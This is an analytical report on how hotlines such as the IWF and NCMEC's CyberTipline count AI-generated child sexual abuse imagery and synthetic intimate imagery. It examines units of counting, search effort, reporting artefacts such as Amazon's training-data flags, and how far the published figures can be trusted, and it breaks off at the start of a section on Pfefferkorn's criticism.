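# How the prevalence of AI-generated sexual abuse imagery is measured, and how far the figures can be trusted

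## Kinds of material, units of counting and basic terms

AI-generated sexual abuse imagery is sexual imagery of children, or of adults who did not consent, that someone made or altered with generative AI. The imagery of children is called AI-generated child sexual abuse material (AI CSAM). The imagery of adults is called synthetic intimate imagery, and consists of nude or sexual images of a real adult, created or shared without that person's consent. This misuse grew quickly once image generators reached the general public in 2022 and 2023, and hotlines, police forces, technology companies, charities and academics have published figures on it since. The figures often differ, in many cases because they measure different things. In a review of the evidence on AI risks for an international group of governments, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judged that such harms are well documented but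 that systematic data on their prevalence and severity remain limited.

This report refers often to two organisations. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British hotline, a body that receives reports of illegal imagery, has analysts assess them and tries to get the imagery removed. Its analysts also search for such imagery themselves. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, where US companies must report suspected CSAM they become aware of.

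### Three kinds of material

A wholly synthetic image is not based on any particular photograph, and the person in it may not exist. An altered image starts from an ordinary picture of a real child or adult. Software removes the clothing ("nudifying") or puts the person's face on a sexual image of somebody else (a face swap). Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025), in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, class nudifying as a form of deepfake, a general term for photographs or video edited with AI tools. A third kind is made when an offender uses AI to turn real CSAM into new scenes. Analysts often see new imagery of well-known victims, according to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*.

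These differences affect measurement. A classmate whose photo has been nudified can answer a survey or send a complaint. Wholly synthetic material shows no real child who could do either, so surveys of victims miss it. A reworked abuse image shows a child whom the police may have identified years ago, but the new file won't match any list of known files used to check uploads.

These categories overlap in practice. A generator can reproduce a real child's likeness without anyone having edited a photograph of that child. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that when a real abuse image has been partly edited, investigators may not be able to tell whether it shows a child in danger now, a survivor found long ago or a fabrication. Published totals seldom separate the categories. The IWF breaks down its 2025 figure for AI images by severity, sex and age, but not by whether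 the images were based on a real child.

The scope is narrower for adults. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026) defines non-consensual intimate imagery as imagery of a real and identifiable person, which excludes invented adults. Existing guidance does not settle how close a likeness must be for a person to count as identifiable.

### Why "sexualised" is wider than "illegal"

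Countries differ on how they treat sexual images of children who do not exist, because some base their law on what the image shows and others on harm to an actual child. England and Wales take the first approach, treating a realistic AI image the same as a photograph and covering cartoons and other non-realistic pictures under a separate offence. In the United States, Mai and colleagues explain, the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that freedom of speech protects wholly synthetic images, unless they are obscene or show an identifiable real child. A federal appeals court applied that precedent on 25 August 2026 when it upheld the dismissal of a charge of possessing AI-generated images, according to *U.S. v. Anderegg*, a case summary from the bar association ISBA. The ruling did not affect the charges of producing and distributing them.

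Laws vary within Europe too. Three of the 48 states that have ratified the Lanzarote Convention, the Council of Europe's treaty on child sexual abuse, have opted out of criminalising the production and possession of realistic images of non-existent children, according to ECPAT's *Terminology Guidelines for the Protection of Children from Sexual Exploitation* (2025). The IWF nonetheless describes AI CSAM as still legal in some EU member states. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) announced that EU negotiators had agreed in June 2026 on a directive with updated definitions.

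Laws on adult imagery also differ on whether creating it is a crime. England and Wales now criminalise both creating and sharing it, while the US federal statute of 2025 covers only distribution. A deepfake that its maker never shared could therefore appear in crime statistics for England and Wales but not in US federal ones.

"Sexualised" is a looser word than any of these legal terms. Most countries have no legal definition of it, according to ECPAT. Context can matter more than the picture, as when someone reposts a family snapshot of a child in swimwear on a pornographic site and it becomes a sexualised image. In October 2025 the IWF began grading images as "exploitative" if they fell below the criminal threshold but were sexualised, were linked to a known victim or showed someone whose age analysts could not confirm. This category is not specific to AI. IWF staff placed more than 72,000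 images in it in just over two months, according to the organisation's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*.

An early AI figure shows how much the choice of label and denominator can matter. In one month of 2023, the IWF found over 20,000 AI-generated images on one forum, of which its analysts judged about 3,000 criminal, according to NCMEC's *Briefly*. That is 15%, but Ó Ciardha and colleagues give the criminal share as 27%. For 3,000 images to make up 27%, the total must be about 11,000, so the higher percentage presumably refers only to the images that analysts selected for assessment.

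### Units of counting

A hypothetical case shows how counts depend on the unit chosen. One person makes 500 images of two children in 900 attempts, because the software refuses some requests and botches others. The person posts 50 of the images on one web page and repeats 20 of them on each of two other pages. The site hosting the third page shrinks images on upload. Visitors open the pages 6,000 times, and four visitors each send a report to a hotline.

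| Unit | Number in this case | Who typically publishes such figures |
|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | 1 | Police, courts, surveys |
| Depicted person | 2 | Surveys of victims, police |
| Web page (URL) | 3 | Hotlines |
| Report | 4 | Hotlines, the CyberTipline |
| Distinct image posted | 50 | Hotlines, researchers |
| Unique file | 70 | Hotlines, through lists of file fingerprints |
| File on display, copies included | 90 | Platforms, researchers |
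| Image created | 500 | Police, after seizing a device |
| Generation attempt | 900 | AI companies |
| View | 6,000 | Platforms |

All of these numbers are correct. Suppose that a year later someone reposts the same 50 images on six pages, and twelve people report them. Reports have tripled and pages have doubled, but the number of images, children and creators has not changed.

The count of 70 unique files depends on how files are matched. Hotlines identify a file by its hash, a digital fingerprint that a program calculates from the file's contents. Changing a single pixel gives a different hash, so the 20 shrunken copies on the third page are counted as 20 new files. Platforms also use perceptual hashes, which match pictures that look alike and would bring the total down to about 50.

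The IWF also counts a collage of many small pictures as one image, and a video as one item whether it lasts a few seconds or more than an hour. It records no details of individual children in collages or videos. Adding up the children in its single images would not give the number of victims, because the same child may appear repeatedly. AI's share of the material depends on whether images or videos are counted. In 2025 AI-generated images were 1% of the criminal images the IWF recorded (4,586 of 449,298). The share for videos was about 5%, based on the 3,443 AI-generated videos and 63,682 criminal videos that IWF (2026) reported.

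Real cases are as hard to count as the invented one. In the American prosecution mentioned above, Meta flagged one image that the defendant had sent to a minor. Techlicious reported that investigators who followed it up found hundreds of AI-generated images on the defendant's devices. The Independent, drawing on a court filing, put the number at more than 13,000, many of them CSAM. Statistics could therefore record this case as one flagged image, one defendant, or anywhere from hundreds to more than 13,000 files.

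### Volume and prevalence, stock and flow

Volume is a count, such as 4,586 images. Prevalence is the share of a defined population that has some property at a given time or over a given period. The population can consist of images, views or people, and readers can't interpret the share without knowing which. The 1% above is a share of the criminal images that one hotline recorded in one year, not of all CSAM or all images online. The IWF says its findings "should not be interpreted as a measure of global prevalence."

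One reason for that warning is that counts depend on detection effort, meaning how much people search, scan and review, and where. The IWF employs 17 analysts to search for material and handle reports. If it hired 17 more, its counts would almost certainly rise even if nothing online had changed.

Stock is the amount online at a given moment, and flow is the amount that arrives over a period. If offenders post 100 new items a day and each stays up for ten days, about 1,000 items are online at any moment and 36,500 appear over a year. If hotlines get each item removed in two days, the stock drops to about 200 but the flow remains 36,500 a year, so a count of new items would not show the improvement.

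Hotline figures mostly describe flows into the hotline's own records. The IWF's *Internet Watch Foundation Annual Report 2025* reports 317,101 new images and videos added to its hash list that year. These files were new to the list, but some may have circulated for years before an analyst saw them.

### What outsiders cannot see

All of these counts measure the circulation of images, which is easier to observe than their creation. A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can log requests and block some of them. Once people download a model and run it themselves, its developer can no longer see what they do with it, as Mai and colleagues explain. An image generated on a private device and never sent to anyone isn't counted unless the police seize the device. In the invented case, 450 of the 500 images are of this kind. Nobody knows the real proportion, and there is no reason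 to think it stays constant from year to year.

The law also limits who can check the counts that do exist. According to Kale and colleagues, hotlines and law enforcement in the United States and similar countries may lawfully access CSAM, AI developers may do so only in narrow circumstances, and the general public may not. Developers, but not the public, can obtain lists of hashes for matching. It would generally be a crime for an outside statistician to obtain a random 200 of the IWF's 4,586 AI images and label them again, a check that would be possible in most other fields. The restriction protects the children in the images, and few people would want it lifted, but outsiders mostly have to take the labels on trust.

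Internal checks partly fill this gap. The IWF has a five-person quality assurance team that checks assessments for accuracy and consistency and reports to a different director from the rest of the hotline. The IWF's methodology page doesn't include an error rate from these checks. England and Wales have created a legal defence for approved organisations that test whether AI systems can produce CSAM, but it was not yet in operation in November 2026. It is intended for this testing, not for rechecking totals.

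US federal law does not ban possessing sexual imagery of adults, so American researchers can examine it more freely than imagery of children, but they cannot tell from a picture whether the person in it consented.

### Terms for error

Anyone who labels an image answers up to three questions: is it sexual or criminal, does it show a child, and did AI make it? People and classifiers (programs that assign content to categories) sometimes get each of these wrong, and four terms describe their errors.

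Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a reviewer, classifier or survey question identifies. If a batch contains 100 AI-generated images and an analyst identifies 90, sensitivity is 90%. Specificity is the share of non-cases correctly identified as non-cases. If the batch also contains 900 camera-taken images and the analyst correctly labels 855 of them, specificity is 95%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-cases wrongly identified as cases, here the 5% of camera-taken images that the analyst labels AI-generated. The base rate is the share of true cases in the material under review, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. When the base rate is very low, even a small false-positive rate can mean that much of the total is wrongly identified.

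It has become harder to tell whether an image is AI-generated. IWF analysts used to recognise many synthetic images by their overly polished look, but in 2025 they also found some that were grainy, badly lit and ordinary. ECPAT warns that an image can also appear AI-generated when there is a real victim to find. Judging age was difficult before AI. The IWF assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from the British police database in 2025 and classed a significant proportion as non-criminal, often because the content fell below the legal threshold or staff could not be certain that it showed a child.

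### From an image to a published figure

For an image to be included in any published figure, a search must be able to reach it, someone must find it and label it, it must meet the counting rule, and an organisation must publish the total. Material can be left out at each step, and labelling errors can also add material that does not belong.

In the invented case, there are 500 images, but a search can reach only the 50 that the person posted. Had the person shared them in an encrypted chat, that number would be close to zero. *The Deepfakes We Missed* (2026) observes that IWF coverage leans towards the open web and reporting channels accessible from the UK, and so undercounts distribution through encrypted channels. If the site has deleted the first page by the time an analyst arrives, the analyst finds only the 20 images that appear on both of the other two pages. The analyst judges 16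 of them criminal and recognises 12 of those as AI-generated. The other four go into the statistics as ordinary CSAM. The AI-generated count is 12 if the counting rule drops duplicates and 24 if it includes them.

The last step is choosing what to publish, and this choice matters. For 2025, the IWF's executive summary features AI-generated videos, which rose more than 260-fold from the year before, to 3,443. The IWF's web page on AI imagery opens with the 4,586 AI-generated images, which were 1% of the criminal images it recorded.

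## Counts made by hotlines

A file usually enters the IWF's statistics because an outsider reported a web address or an IWF analyst found it while searching. Children can also send in sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, and the IWF grades files for the British police. It covers the publicly accessible internet, including the dark web, which people reach through software that hides their identity and location. It leaves peer-to-peer networks, encrypted chats and most material behind a paywall to the police, according to the IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023).

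### How the IWF handles a report

An analyst opens the reported page and decides whether anything on it breaks UK law. If so, the IWF tries to get the material removed and calls the report "actioned". In 2022, only 12% of reports from outside the IWF pointed to criminal material, or 26% counting repeat reports of the same page. Yet in 2025 the IWF confirmed 311,610 of the 451,210 reports it assessed, or 69%, so most confirmed reports probably start with its own searches.

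If an AI image is realistic enough for UK law to treat it as a photograph, the analyst gives it a severity category. Category A covers penetrative sexual activity, sexual activity with an animal, and sadism. Category B covers non-penetrative sexual activity, and Category C covers other indecent images, such as sexual posing. Criminal cartoons and other non-realistic pictures get no category. The IWF records them as "prohibited images", which only some published totals include.

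Analysts also tag AI material, but in 2024 they did so only if a file's source or metadata (information stored in the file about how it was made) pointed to AI, so the true number could be higher, according to the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse*. Metadata seldom helps. When the IWF checked 12,148 AI images from one forum, 86% had no useful metadata.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) publishes separate counts of reports and files. A report normally concerns one web page, which may hold a single criminal AI image or thousands. Once a file has a hash, analysts do not assess identical copies.

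### The forum study of September 2023

The IWF at first found little AI CSAM in its ordinary work, identifying 15 web pages with criminal AI imagery from May to October 2023. For a separate study, its analysts identified all 20,254 AI-generated images that users posted in September 2023 to one dark web forum devoted to CSAM.

Staff set aside 9,146 images that showed no children or were clearly not criminal. Twelve analysts then spent a combined 87.5 hours on the remaining 11,108, about 28 seconds per image. They judged 2,562 to be criminal and realistic enough to pass as photographs, and another 416 to be criminal prohibited images. The total of 2,978 is 27% of the images assessed and 15% of the images posted.

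The 15% is the better estimate of the share of the forum's AI imagery that was criminal, because staff had picked the 11,108 images for looking likely to be criminal. The estimate assumes that the first sift was accurate, but small errors in the sift would barely change it. If 2% of the 9,146 images that staff set aside were in fact criminal, the share would rise to 15.6%.

Analysts assessed and rejected 8,130 images. More than half of these (4,340) showed children but did not meet the criminal threshold. Analysts rejected only 390 because they could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult.

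The IWF listed three limits of the study. It covered only one forum, the forum's users leaned towards less explicit imagery and imagery of girls, and a few regular creators had posted large batches. The third limit is serious because twenty thousand images from a handful of people are much weaker evidence about AI CSAM in general than the same number from thousands of people would be. If one prolific creator had left the forum or switched subject, every percentage in the study could have changed.

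The hotline's regular statistics can miss a lot. In the study, analysts found 2,978 criminal images on one forum in one month, but the IWF did not add them to its annual figures, which include just 51 reports with criminal AI imagery for all of 2023.

### The 2024 repeat

The IWF went back to the same forum for another 30 days, from 9 March to 7 April 2024, and published the results in *What has changed in the AI CSAM landscape?* (2024).

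| | September 2023 | March–April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI images posted, duplicates included | 20,254 | 13,906 |
| Images assessed | 11,108, selected as likely criminal | 12,148, everything left after removing duplicates |
| Criminal, realistic | 2,562 | 2,985 |
| Criminal, prohibited images | 416 | 527 |
| All criminal images | 2,978 | 3,512 |
| Criminal share of images assessed | 27% | 29% |
| Criminal share of images posted | 15% | 25% |
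| Category A share of realistic criminal images | 22% | 32% |

Users posted 31% fewer AI images in 2024 than in 2023, but analysts found 18% more criminal ones. Because the method changed between the two counts, the true rise could be smaller or larger than 18%. In 2024 analysts assessed every image, which may have caught criminal images that the 2023 sift would have missed and so exaggerated the rise. They also removed duplicates, which lowered the 2024 count. If the 2023 count included duplicates, the true rise was larger.

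Depending on the denominator, the criminal share rose either slightly, from 27% to 29%, or by two-thirds, from 15% to 25%. Either way, the study cannot distinguish a change in AI imagery from a change in who was posting it.

The IWF took the growing share of Category A images as a sign that the technology and its users were getting better at complex scenes. That is plausible, but the group of regular creators had also partly changed between the two studies, and new creators with different preferences could also have caused the increase.

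Analysts also judged 2,980 of the non-criminal images of children to be sexually exploitative. A definition that included these would have almost doubled the count for the month.

### Annual counts for 2024 and 2025

The IWF's annual figures come from its regular work. It recorded 193 reports with realistic AI CSAM in 2024 and 491 in 2025, according to IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The 2025 reports contained 8,029 realistic images and videos. Videos rose from 13 to 3,443, and the total for both years was 15,036 files. Subtraction gives the number of still images in each year:

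- Files in 2024: 15,036 − 8,029 = 7,007
- Still images in 2024: 7,007 − 13 = 6,994
- Still images in 2025: 8,029 − 3,443 = 4,586

Still images therefore fell by 34% in a year that the IWF described as a record for AI CSAM. The direction and size of the change depend on what one counts:

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports with realistic AI CSAM | 193 | 491 | +154% |
| Realistic images and videos | 7,007 | 8,029 | +15% |
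| Realistic still images | 6,994 | 4,586 | −34% |
| Realistic videos | 13 | 3,443 | +26,385% |
| Prohibited images and videos | 581 | 82 | −86% |

IWF analysts think offenders may have moved from still images to video as open-source video generators became available in 2025. The IWF does not record this systematically, so it is only the analysts' impression, though they are well placed to judge. The fall in still images could also mean that analysts came across fewer large collections. Reports with realistic AI CSAM led to an average of 36 files each in 2024 and 16 in 2025.

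AI CSAM makes up a very small share of the hotline's reports. The 491 reports were about 0.16% of the 311,610 that the IWF confirmed in 2025. The share was 0.07% in 2024, based on the 291,273 confirmed reports given in INHOPE's *IWF Annual Data & Insights Report reveals record level*. Because the share more than doubled, the IWF's growing overall caseload cannot explain the rise in AI reports, although a shift of search effort towards AI material could.

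AI-generated material makes up a larger share of files than of reports, at 1% of criminal images and 5% of criminal videos in 2025. One reason is that people tend to share AI CSAM in bulk, so a single report can lead to many files. The two shares may also be based on different pools of material, because the IWF assesses files from the police database that do not arrive as ordinary reports.

INHOPE, an international association of hotlines, repeats the IWF's figures on its page, so it does not provide a second measurement. The IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) describes AI CSAM as a relatively small share of the illegal material that hotlines around the world handle. This description is consistent with the IWF's numbers but gives no figure for other hotlines.

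### Percentage growth from a small base

*Harm without limits* also contains the most striking growth figure, a 26,385% increase in AI-generated videos. The arithmetic is correct:

(3,443 − 13) ÷ 13 × 100 ≈ 26,385%

The IWF found about 265 times as many AI-generated sexual abuse videos in 2025 as in 2024. The size of the increase depends heavily on the 2024 count, which was 13. If analysts had found 30 videos that year, the same 2025 count would have given an increase of about 11,400%. Each extra video in 2025 adds almost eight percentage points. In January 2026, the IWF's *AI becoming ‘child sexual abuse machine’ adding to ‘dangerous’ record levels* (2026) reported 3,440 videos and a rise of 26,362%. The later count included three more videos, which raised the growth rate by 23 percentage points.

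The count of 13 also seems low even for 2024. In the 30 days of the second forum study, analysts found nine AI-generated videos on that forum. The IWF did not report how many of the nine were criminal, and it excludes the forum studies from its annual figures. Still, finding nine in a month on one site suggests that a more determined search would have found more than 13 in a year.

Despite these problems, the evidence supports a very large increase in the videos the IWF encountered, though not the claim that 265 times as many existed. A few missed videos in 2024 cannot account for more than 3,400 in 2025, and analysts saw the videos develop from simple clips into long scenes with several characters.

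Growth in reports also depends on the months compared. In July 2025 the IWF (2025) announced a 400% rise in web pages with AI CSAM, from 42 in the first half of 2024 to 210 in the first half of 2025. In November the IWF (2025) compared January to October of each year and reported a 114% rise, from 199 to 426. The full-year rise was 154%. If the July figures use the same definition as the annual ones, reports rose 86% between the second halves of the two years, from 151 to 281. The 400% figure is largely due to the small number of reports in the first half of 2024.

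### How large batches move the totals

One find can change a year's file count. In early 2024 the IWF found a video shared alongside almost 5,000 AI-generated images, more than all the realistic AI stills it recorded in 2025. Not all of them would have been criminal, but if 29% were, as in the second forum study, a batch of that size would add about 1,450 images to the file count and might add only one report to the count of reports.

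Such batches seem to have affected the figures for late 2025. In its November release, the IWF reported 2,621 Category A files for January to October 2024, or 41% of all illegal AI material, and 3,086 for the same months of 2025, or 56%. These shares imply that the total number of files fell by about 14%, from about 6,400 to about 5,500, while reports more than doubled. By the end of December the 2025 total had reached 8,029, so roughly 2,500 files, almost a third of the year's total, entered the records in the last two months.

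Few of these late additions can have been in Category A, the most severe category. The full-year figures include 2,233 Category A videos and about 1,050 Category A still images (23% of 4,586). The total of roughly 3,300 is only about 200 more than in October. A few large sets of less severe images would produce this pattern, although the IWF may also have regraded earlier files.

The November release also presented a rise in the Category A share, from 41% to 56%, as a sign that AI material was becoming more extreme. Over the whole of 2025, the share was about 41%, the same as in the first ten months of 2024. The November figures were accurate for the months they covered, but the rise did not last until the end of the year.

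### Why published totals differ

Publications give different IWF totals for 2024. Some give 245 reports with AI CSAM and others give 193, because the larger number includes 52 reports with prohibited images only. The IWF originally counted 7,644 AI files for that year, of which 7,063 were realistic and 581 were prohibited. The two-year total implies 7,007 realistic files, which is 56 fewer. Regrading or the removal of duplicates could explain the difference.

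The growth rate depends slightly on which of the two totals it is measured from. In March 2026 the IWF announced a 14% rise in AI images and videos, in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high as public backs clampdown* (2026). That matches a rise from the original total of 7,063, whereas starting from 7,007 gives 15%. Including prohibited images lowers the rise to 6%, from 7,644 to 8,111.

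For 2025, the IWF's data page gives 4,586 realistic still images, but news coverage from October 2026 gives 4,512. The most likely explanation is a later correction. The IWF has revised other totals by small amounts, such as its confirmed reports for 2025, which it lowered from 312,030 to 311,610. Prohibited images do not explain the gap of 74, because the 4,586 already excludes them. Nor do the 180 collages, since removing them would leave 4,406. Revisions this small do not affect any conclusion about the trend, but the choice of whether to count reports, images or videos can.

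### The first half of 2026

In September 2026 the IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI-generated images of child sexual abuse in the first six months of the year than in all of 2025. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives the number as 6,310, 40% more than the 4,512 for 2025. If the earlier figure of 4,586 is used instead of 4,512, the increase is 38%.

The "40% more" comparison is correct, but 2025 was a low year for still images. The 6,310 images counted in the first half of 2026 are 10% fewer than the 6,994 counted in all of 2024. Monthly averages give a fairer comparison because the 2026 count covers only six months. They were about 583 images in 2024, 382 in 2025 and 1,052 in the first half of 2026. The 2026 average was therefore 2.8 times that of 2025 and 1.8 times that of 2024. This is a substantial rise compared with either year, but the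 "40% more" headline does not show the fall from 2024 to 2025.

Pandey notes that the new figures cover only still images. bdnews24 (2026), in *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, missed this distinction when it reported that the volume of AI-generated "material" had passed the total for 2025. That total was 8,029 including videos, which is more than the 6,310 images counted in the first half of 2026. Without the number of videos for the same period, it is unclear whether the material as a whole passed the 2025 total.

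Doubling the 6,310 to forecast the total for 2026 would also be risky. Scaling the January to October 2025 count up to twelve months, for example, gives about 6,600 files, well short of the 8,029 that the IWF eventually recorded.

### How search effort affects the counts

The IWF itself says that its total for AI videos depends partly on where analysts look and on what the public reports. A simple formula shows why this matters:

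Count = files online × share within the IWF's reach × share of those found × share of those tagged as AI

Suppose that 100,000 criminal AI files are online, 20% are within analysts' reach, analysts find 5% of those, and they tag 80% of what they find as AI-generated. The count is 800. The next year analysts spend more time on AI forums and find 10%, but the images look more realistic and they tag only 60%. The count rises by 50% to 1,200, although the number of files online has not changed. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many such files are really online, what share is within reach, or what share of those analysts find.

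In 2023, the IWF explained that its analysts mostly searched places known to hold large amounts of CSAM showing real children, and that it might later look harder for AI material "in an effort to increase the statistics". Doing so would have left less time for places where analysts knew they would find imagery of real children. Focusing on those places is sensible for a hotline, whose job is to get imagery removed, but it means that the counts partly reflect the IWF's priorities.

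The hotline's count could also fall while the amount of material grew, if more offenders shared their images only through encrypted networks that the hotline cannot search.

Evidence from outside the hotline can help show whether a rise is due to more than the hotline's own searching. The Stop It Now helpline, which supports people worried about their own sexual behaviour towards children, told the IWF that the number of people who said they had used AI to view or create sexual abuse imagery had doubled in a year. The IWF's searching cannot have caused that increase, although greater awareness of AI might have made callers more likely to mention using it.

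Reports from the public offer another partial check. In 2023 the public sent the IWF 123,667 reports, of which 201 (0.16%) contained AI-generated content, criminal or not. The IWF considered this percentage a better guide to how likely people are to encounter such content than the 0.06% share among all reports. Publicity can still encourage people to report, and they may not recognise AI images. But a yearly count of confirmed AI reports from the public alone would at least remove the effect of analysts deciding to search somewhere new.

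## Reports sent by companies to the US CyberTipline

The CyberTipline depends almost entirely on reports from companies, whereas IWF analysts search for material themselves. It received 21.35 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, and only about 170,000 of them came from the public. More than 2,000 companies are registered to report, but just over 300 sent any reports that year, and five of them sent more than 75% of the total. The reporting practices of a few companies can therefore greatly affect the totals. Amazon alone sent almost three-quarters of the 2025 reports that NCMEC classed as AI-related.

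### How a company makes a report

US companies must report suspected CSAM, but they don't have to search for it. Federal law also doesn't specify what a report must include, as Senator Chuck Grassley (2026) pointed out in a letter to NCMEC. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *How to Fix the Online Child Exploitation Reporting System*, if NCMEC told companies what to look for, courts might treat the companies' searches as government searches, which generally require a warrant. NCMEC therefore hesitates to put even best practices in writing.

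ROOST's *NCMEC Reporting*, a guide to an open-source moderation tool called Coop, describes how a moderator reports files to NCMEC. A file reaches a moderator when it matches the hash of known CSAM, a classifier flags it as possible new CSAM, another user reports it, or a colleague passes it on. Coop then creates one case containing all the media that the file's uploader has ever posted. The moderator chooses an incident type, grades each file by the child's apparent age and what the image shows, and can add any of ten labels. One label means that the moderator believes AI generated the file. Coop sends NCMEC a single report covering the uploader and all the files.

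If a user uploads 300 AI-generated images, a company with a tool that groups them would send one report, while a company that reports every file separately would send 300. Many of the files that companies submit are copies. In 2025 they submitted 29.4 million images, of which 13.9 million were unique, and 26.3 million videos, of which 7.3 million were unique.

Some companies report hash matches automatically, without a moderator viewing the file. A federal appeals court held in 2021 that the government needs a warrant to open a reported file unless the company had already viewed it. NCMEC follows the same rule, so if a company does not state that somebody viewed a file, NCMEC's staff cannot open it to check whether it looks AI-generated.

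### What the "Generative AI" box can mean

The reporting form has one checkbox for AI. NCMEC's technical documentation defines it narrowly, as a sign that the file contains content believed to be AI-generated, but companies have used it for much else. Riana Pfefferkorn, in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, describes at least four things that a tick can mean:

- A user made or shared an AI-generated abuse image.
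- A user typed a prompt asking for one, whether or not the software produced anything.
- A user uploaded existing CSAM to an AI service as part of a prompt.
- An AI company found known CSAM in data it had collected to train a model.

Only the first necessarily involves AI CSAM. In the last case, the image was not made with AI and no user of the AI service did anything wrong. Companies can explain what they mean in a free-text field, but they are not required to.

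NCMEC began counting AI-related reports in January 2023 but did not add the checkbox for flagging files until October of that year, according to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. For most of that first year, companies had no standard way to mark a file as AI-generated.

### The rise from 4,700 to 1.5 million

NCMEC counted 4,700 AI-related reports in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025. It also published half-year figures in *Spike in online crimes against children a “wake-up call”* (2025). Subtracting these from the annual totals gives the number of reports in the second half of each year, which helps show when the increases happened.

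| Period | AI-related reports | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 4,700 | 390 |
| First half of 2024 | 6,835 | 1,140 |
| Second half of 2024 | about 60,000 | 10,000 |
| First half of 2025 | 440,419 | 73,400 |
| Second half of 2025 | about 1.06 million | 177,000 |

The better-known figure for the first half of 2025 comes from the New York Times, which reported in July 2025 that NCMEC had received 485,000 reports. NCMEC gave 440,419 in its September release without explaining the difference.

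About 90% of the 2024 reports arrived in the second half of the year. A jump that sudden looks more like the result of a new reporting channel than a change in offenders' behavior. Amazon opened a new channel in 2024, and its AI division sent 30,759 reports through it that year, according to Pfefferkorn. If Amazon ticked the AI box on all of them, they made up 46% of the 67,000 reports, leaving about 36,000 others.

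### The Amazon reports

Amazon scans data from the public web before using it to train AI models, and it used the new channel to report whatever the scan flagged. Amazon sent 380,000 of the 485,000 reports in the first half of 2025, according to the New York Times. The newspaper presented the total as a flood of AI-generated abuse material. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* recounts that the newspaper added a correction a day later to explain that some reports concerned attempts to create such material. The correction did not mention training data.

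Bloomberg found the explanation in January 2026. Its investigation, reprinted in The Star as *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material*, quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that none of the company's reports concerned AI-generated material. An automatic tool had compared files with a database of known CSAM showing real victims. Amazon had deliberately set an "over-inclusive threshold", so the tool also flagged files that only resembled something in the database.

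At least 78% of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025 therefore did not involve AI-generated images. The share is 86% if calculated from NCMEC's lower total.

The reports also lacked the flagged file, its hash value and any indication of where the file came from. NCMEC told Grassley that "zero reports submitted by Amazon AI Services were actionable" when they reached law enforcement in 2025, according to The Washington Times (2026).

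Amazon later had people review the flagged material. Of the 1,098,047 reports from training data in 2025, Amazon concluded that 4,376 concerned real CSAM. It retracted the other 1,093,671 (99.60%) as false positives, and repeated the figures in its reply to Grassley in April 2026. NCMEC can check the 4,376, because Amazon sent it their web addresses, but the retractions depend on Amazon's own review. Even a small error rate in that review could matter for child protection. If reviewers wrongly cleared one file in a thousand, Amazon retracted about 1,100 valid reports. Such errors would not affect the AI statistics, since Amazon never claimed to have found AI-generated files.

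Excluding the reports that Amazon retracted also reverses the CyberTipline's overall trend. The total rose by about 4%, from 20.5 million in 2024 to 21.35 million in 2025, but without those reports it fell by 1%, to about 20.26 million.

### What the other 400,000 reports contain

NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (March 2026) sorts the remaining AI-related reports into categories. NCMEC later revised one of the numbers on its web page about AI.

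| Reports in 2025, excluding Amazon's | March 2026 | Latest version |
|---|---|---|
| CSAM found in training data | 12,000+ | 12,000+ |
| Users generating or possessing AI CSAM | 7,000+ | 7,000+ |
| Users trying to generate it with an uploaded file and a text prompt | 30,000+ | 30,000+ |
| Users applying AI to a CSAM file, with no text prompt included | 145,000+ | 145,000+ |
| Other uses, such as chat-based exploitation | 3,000+ | 3,000+ |
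| AI involved, but unclear how | 133,000+ | 200,000+ |
| Sum of the categories | 330,000+ | 397,000+ |

The March categories did not add up to the total. Amazon sent 1.1 million of the 1.5 million reports, which leaves about 400,000, but the other categories summed to 70,000 fewer. An earlier version of NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* had the same gap. The latest version nearly closes it by raising the number of undetermined reports to more than 200,000. NCMEC does not explain the revision, but it had most likely left about 67,000 unclear reports out of the categories.

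The latest version also drops Amazon and gives the 2025 total as "more than 400,000". Anyone who compares an older article with the current page could conclude that AI-related reports fell by almost three-quarters. Childlight, a child safety institute, had used the revised figures by November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. CyberTipline Logged More Than 400,000 AI-Linked Reports in 2025*.

About 7,000 reports concern users who generated or possessed AI CSAM, which is less than 2% of the 400,000 and less than 0.5% of the original 1.5 million. This is a minimum because other categories may also include AI CSAM. Some of the 30,000 attempts to generate it with prompts may have succeeded, and the 200,000 unclear reports could also involve it.

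The 145,000 reports without prompts are especially hard to interpret. In March, NCMEC described them as reports of users altering or manipulating CSAM files with AI tools. Its current wording is "engage or alter", which might also cover a person who uploaded an abuse image to a chatbot and got nothing back. If all the reports in these three groups involved AI CSAM, the total would be about 382,000 instead of 7,000, and NCMEC's categories cannot narrow that range.

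The 2025 CyberTipline report also includes a total of more than 182,000 reports of offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI CSAM. This appears to be the sum of 7,000, 30,000 and 145,000. The last figure, about 80% of the total, is for the ambiguous category without prompts.

NCMEC's count of files is more informative because its staff looked at them. From 2023 to 2025 they classed more than 158,000 images and videos from CyberTipline reports as AI-generated. They labelled 14.6 million files of all kinds in 2025, so even if all 158,000 AI files had come from that year, they would have made up only 1.1% of that year's total. This is similar to AI's share of the criminal images that the IWF recorded in 2025, although both organisations may miss the most realistic AI-generated images.

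### Pfefferkorn's criticism and NCMEC's reply

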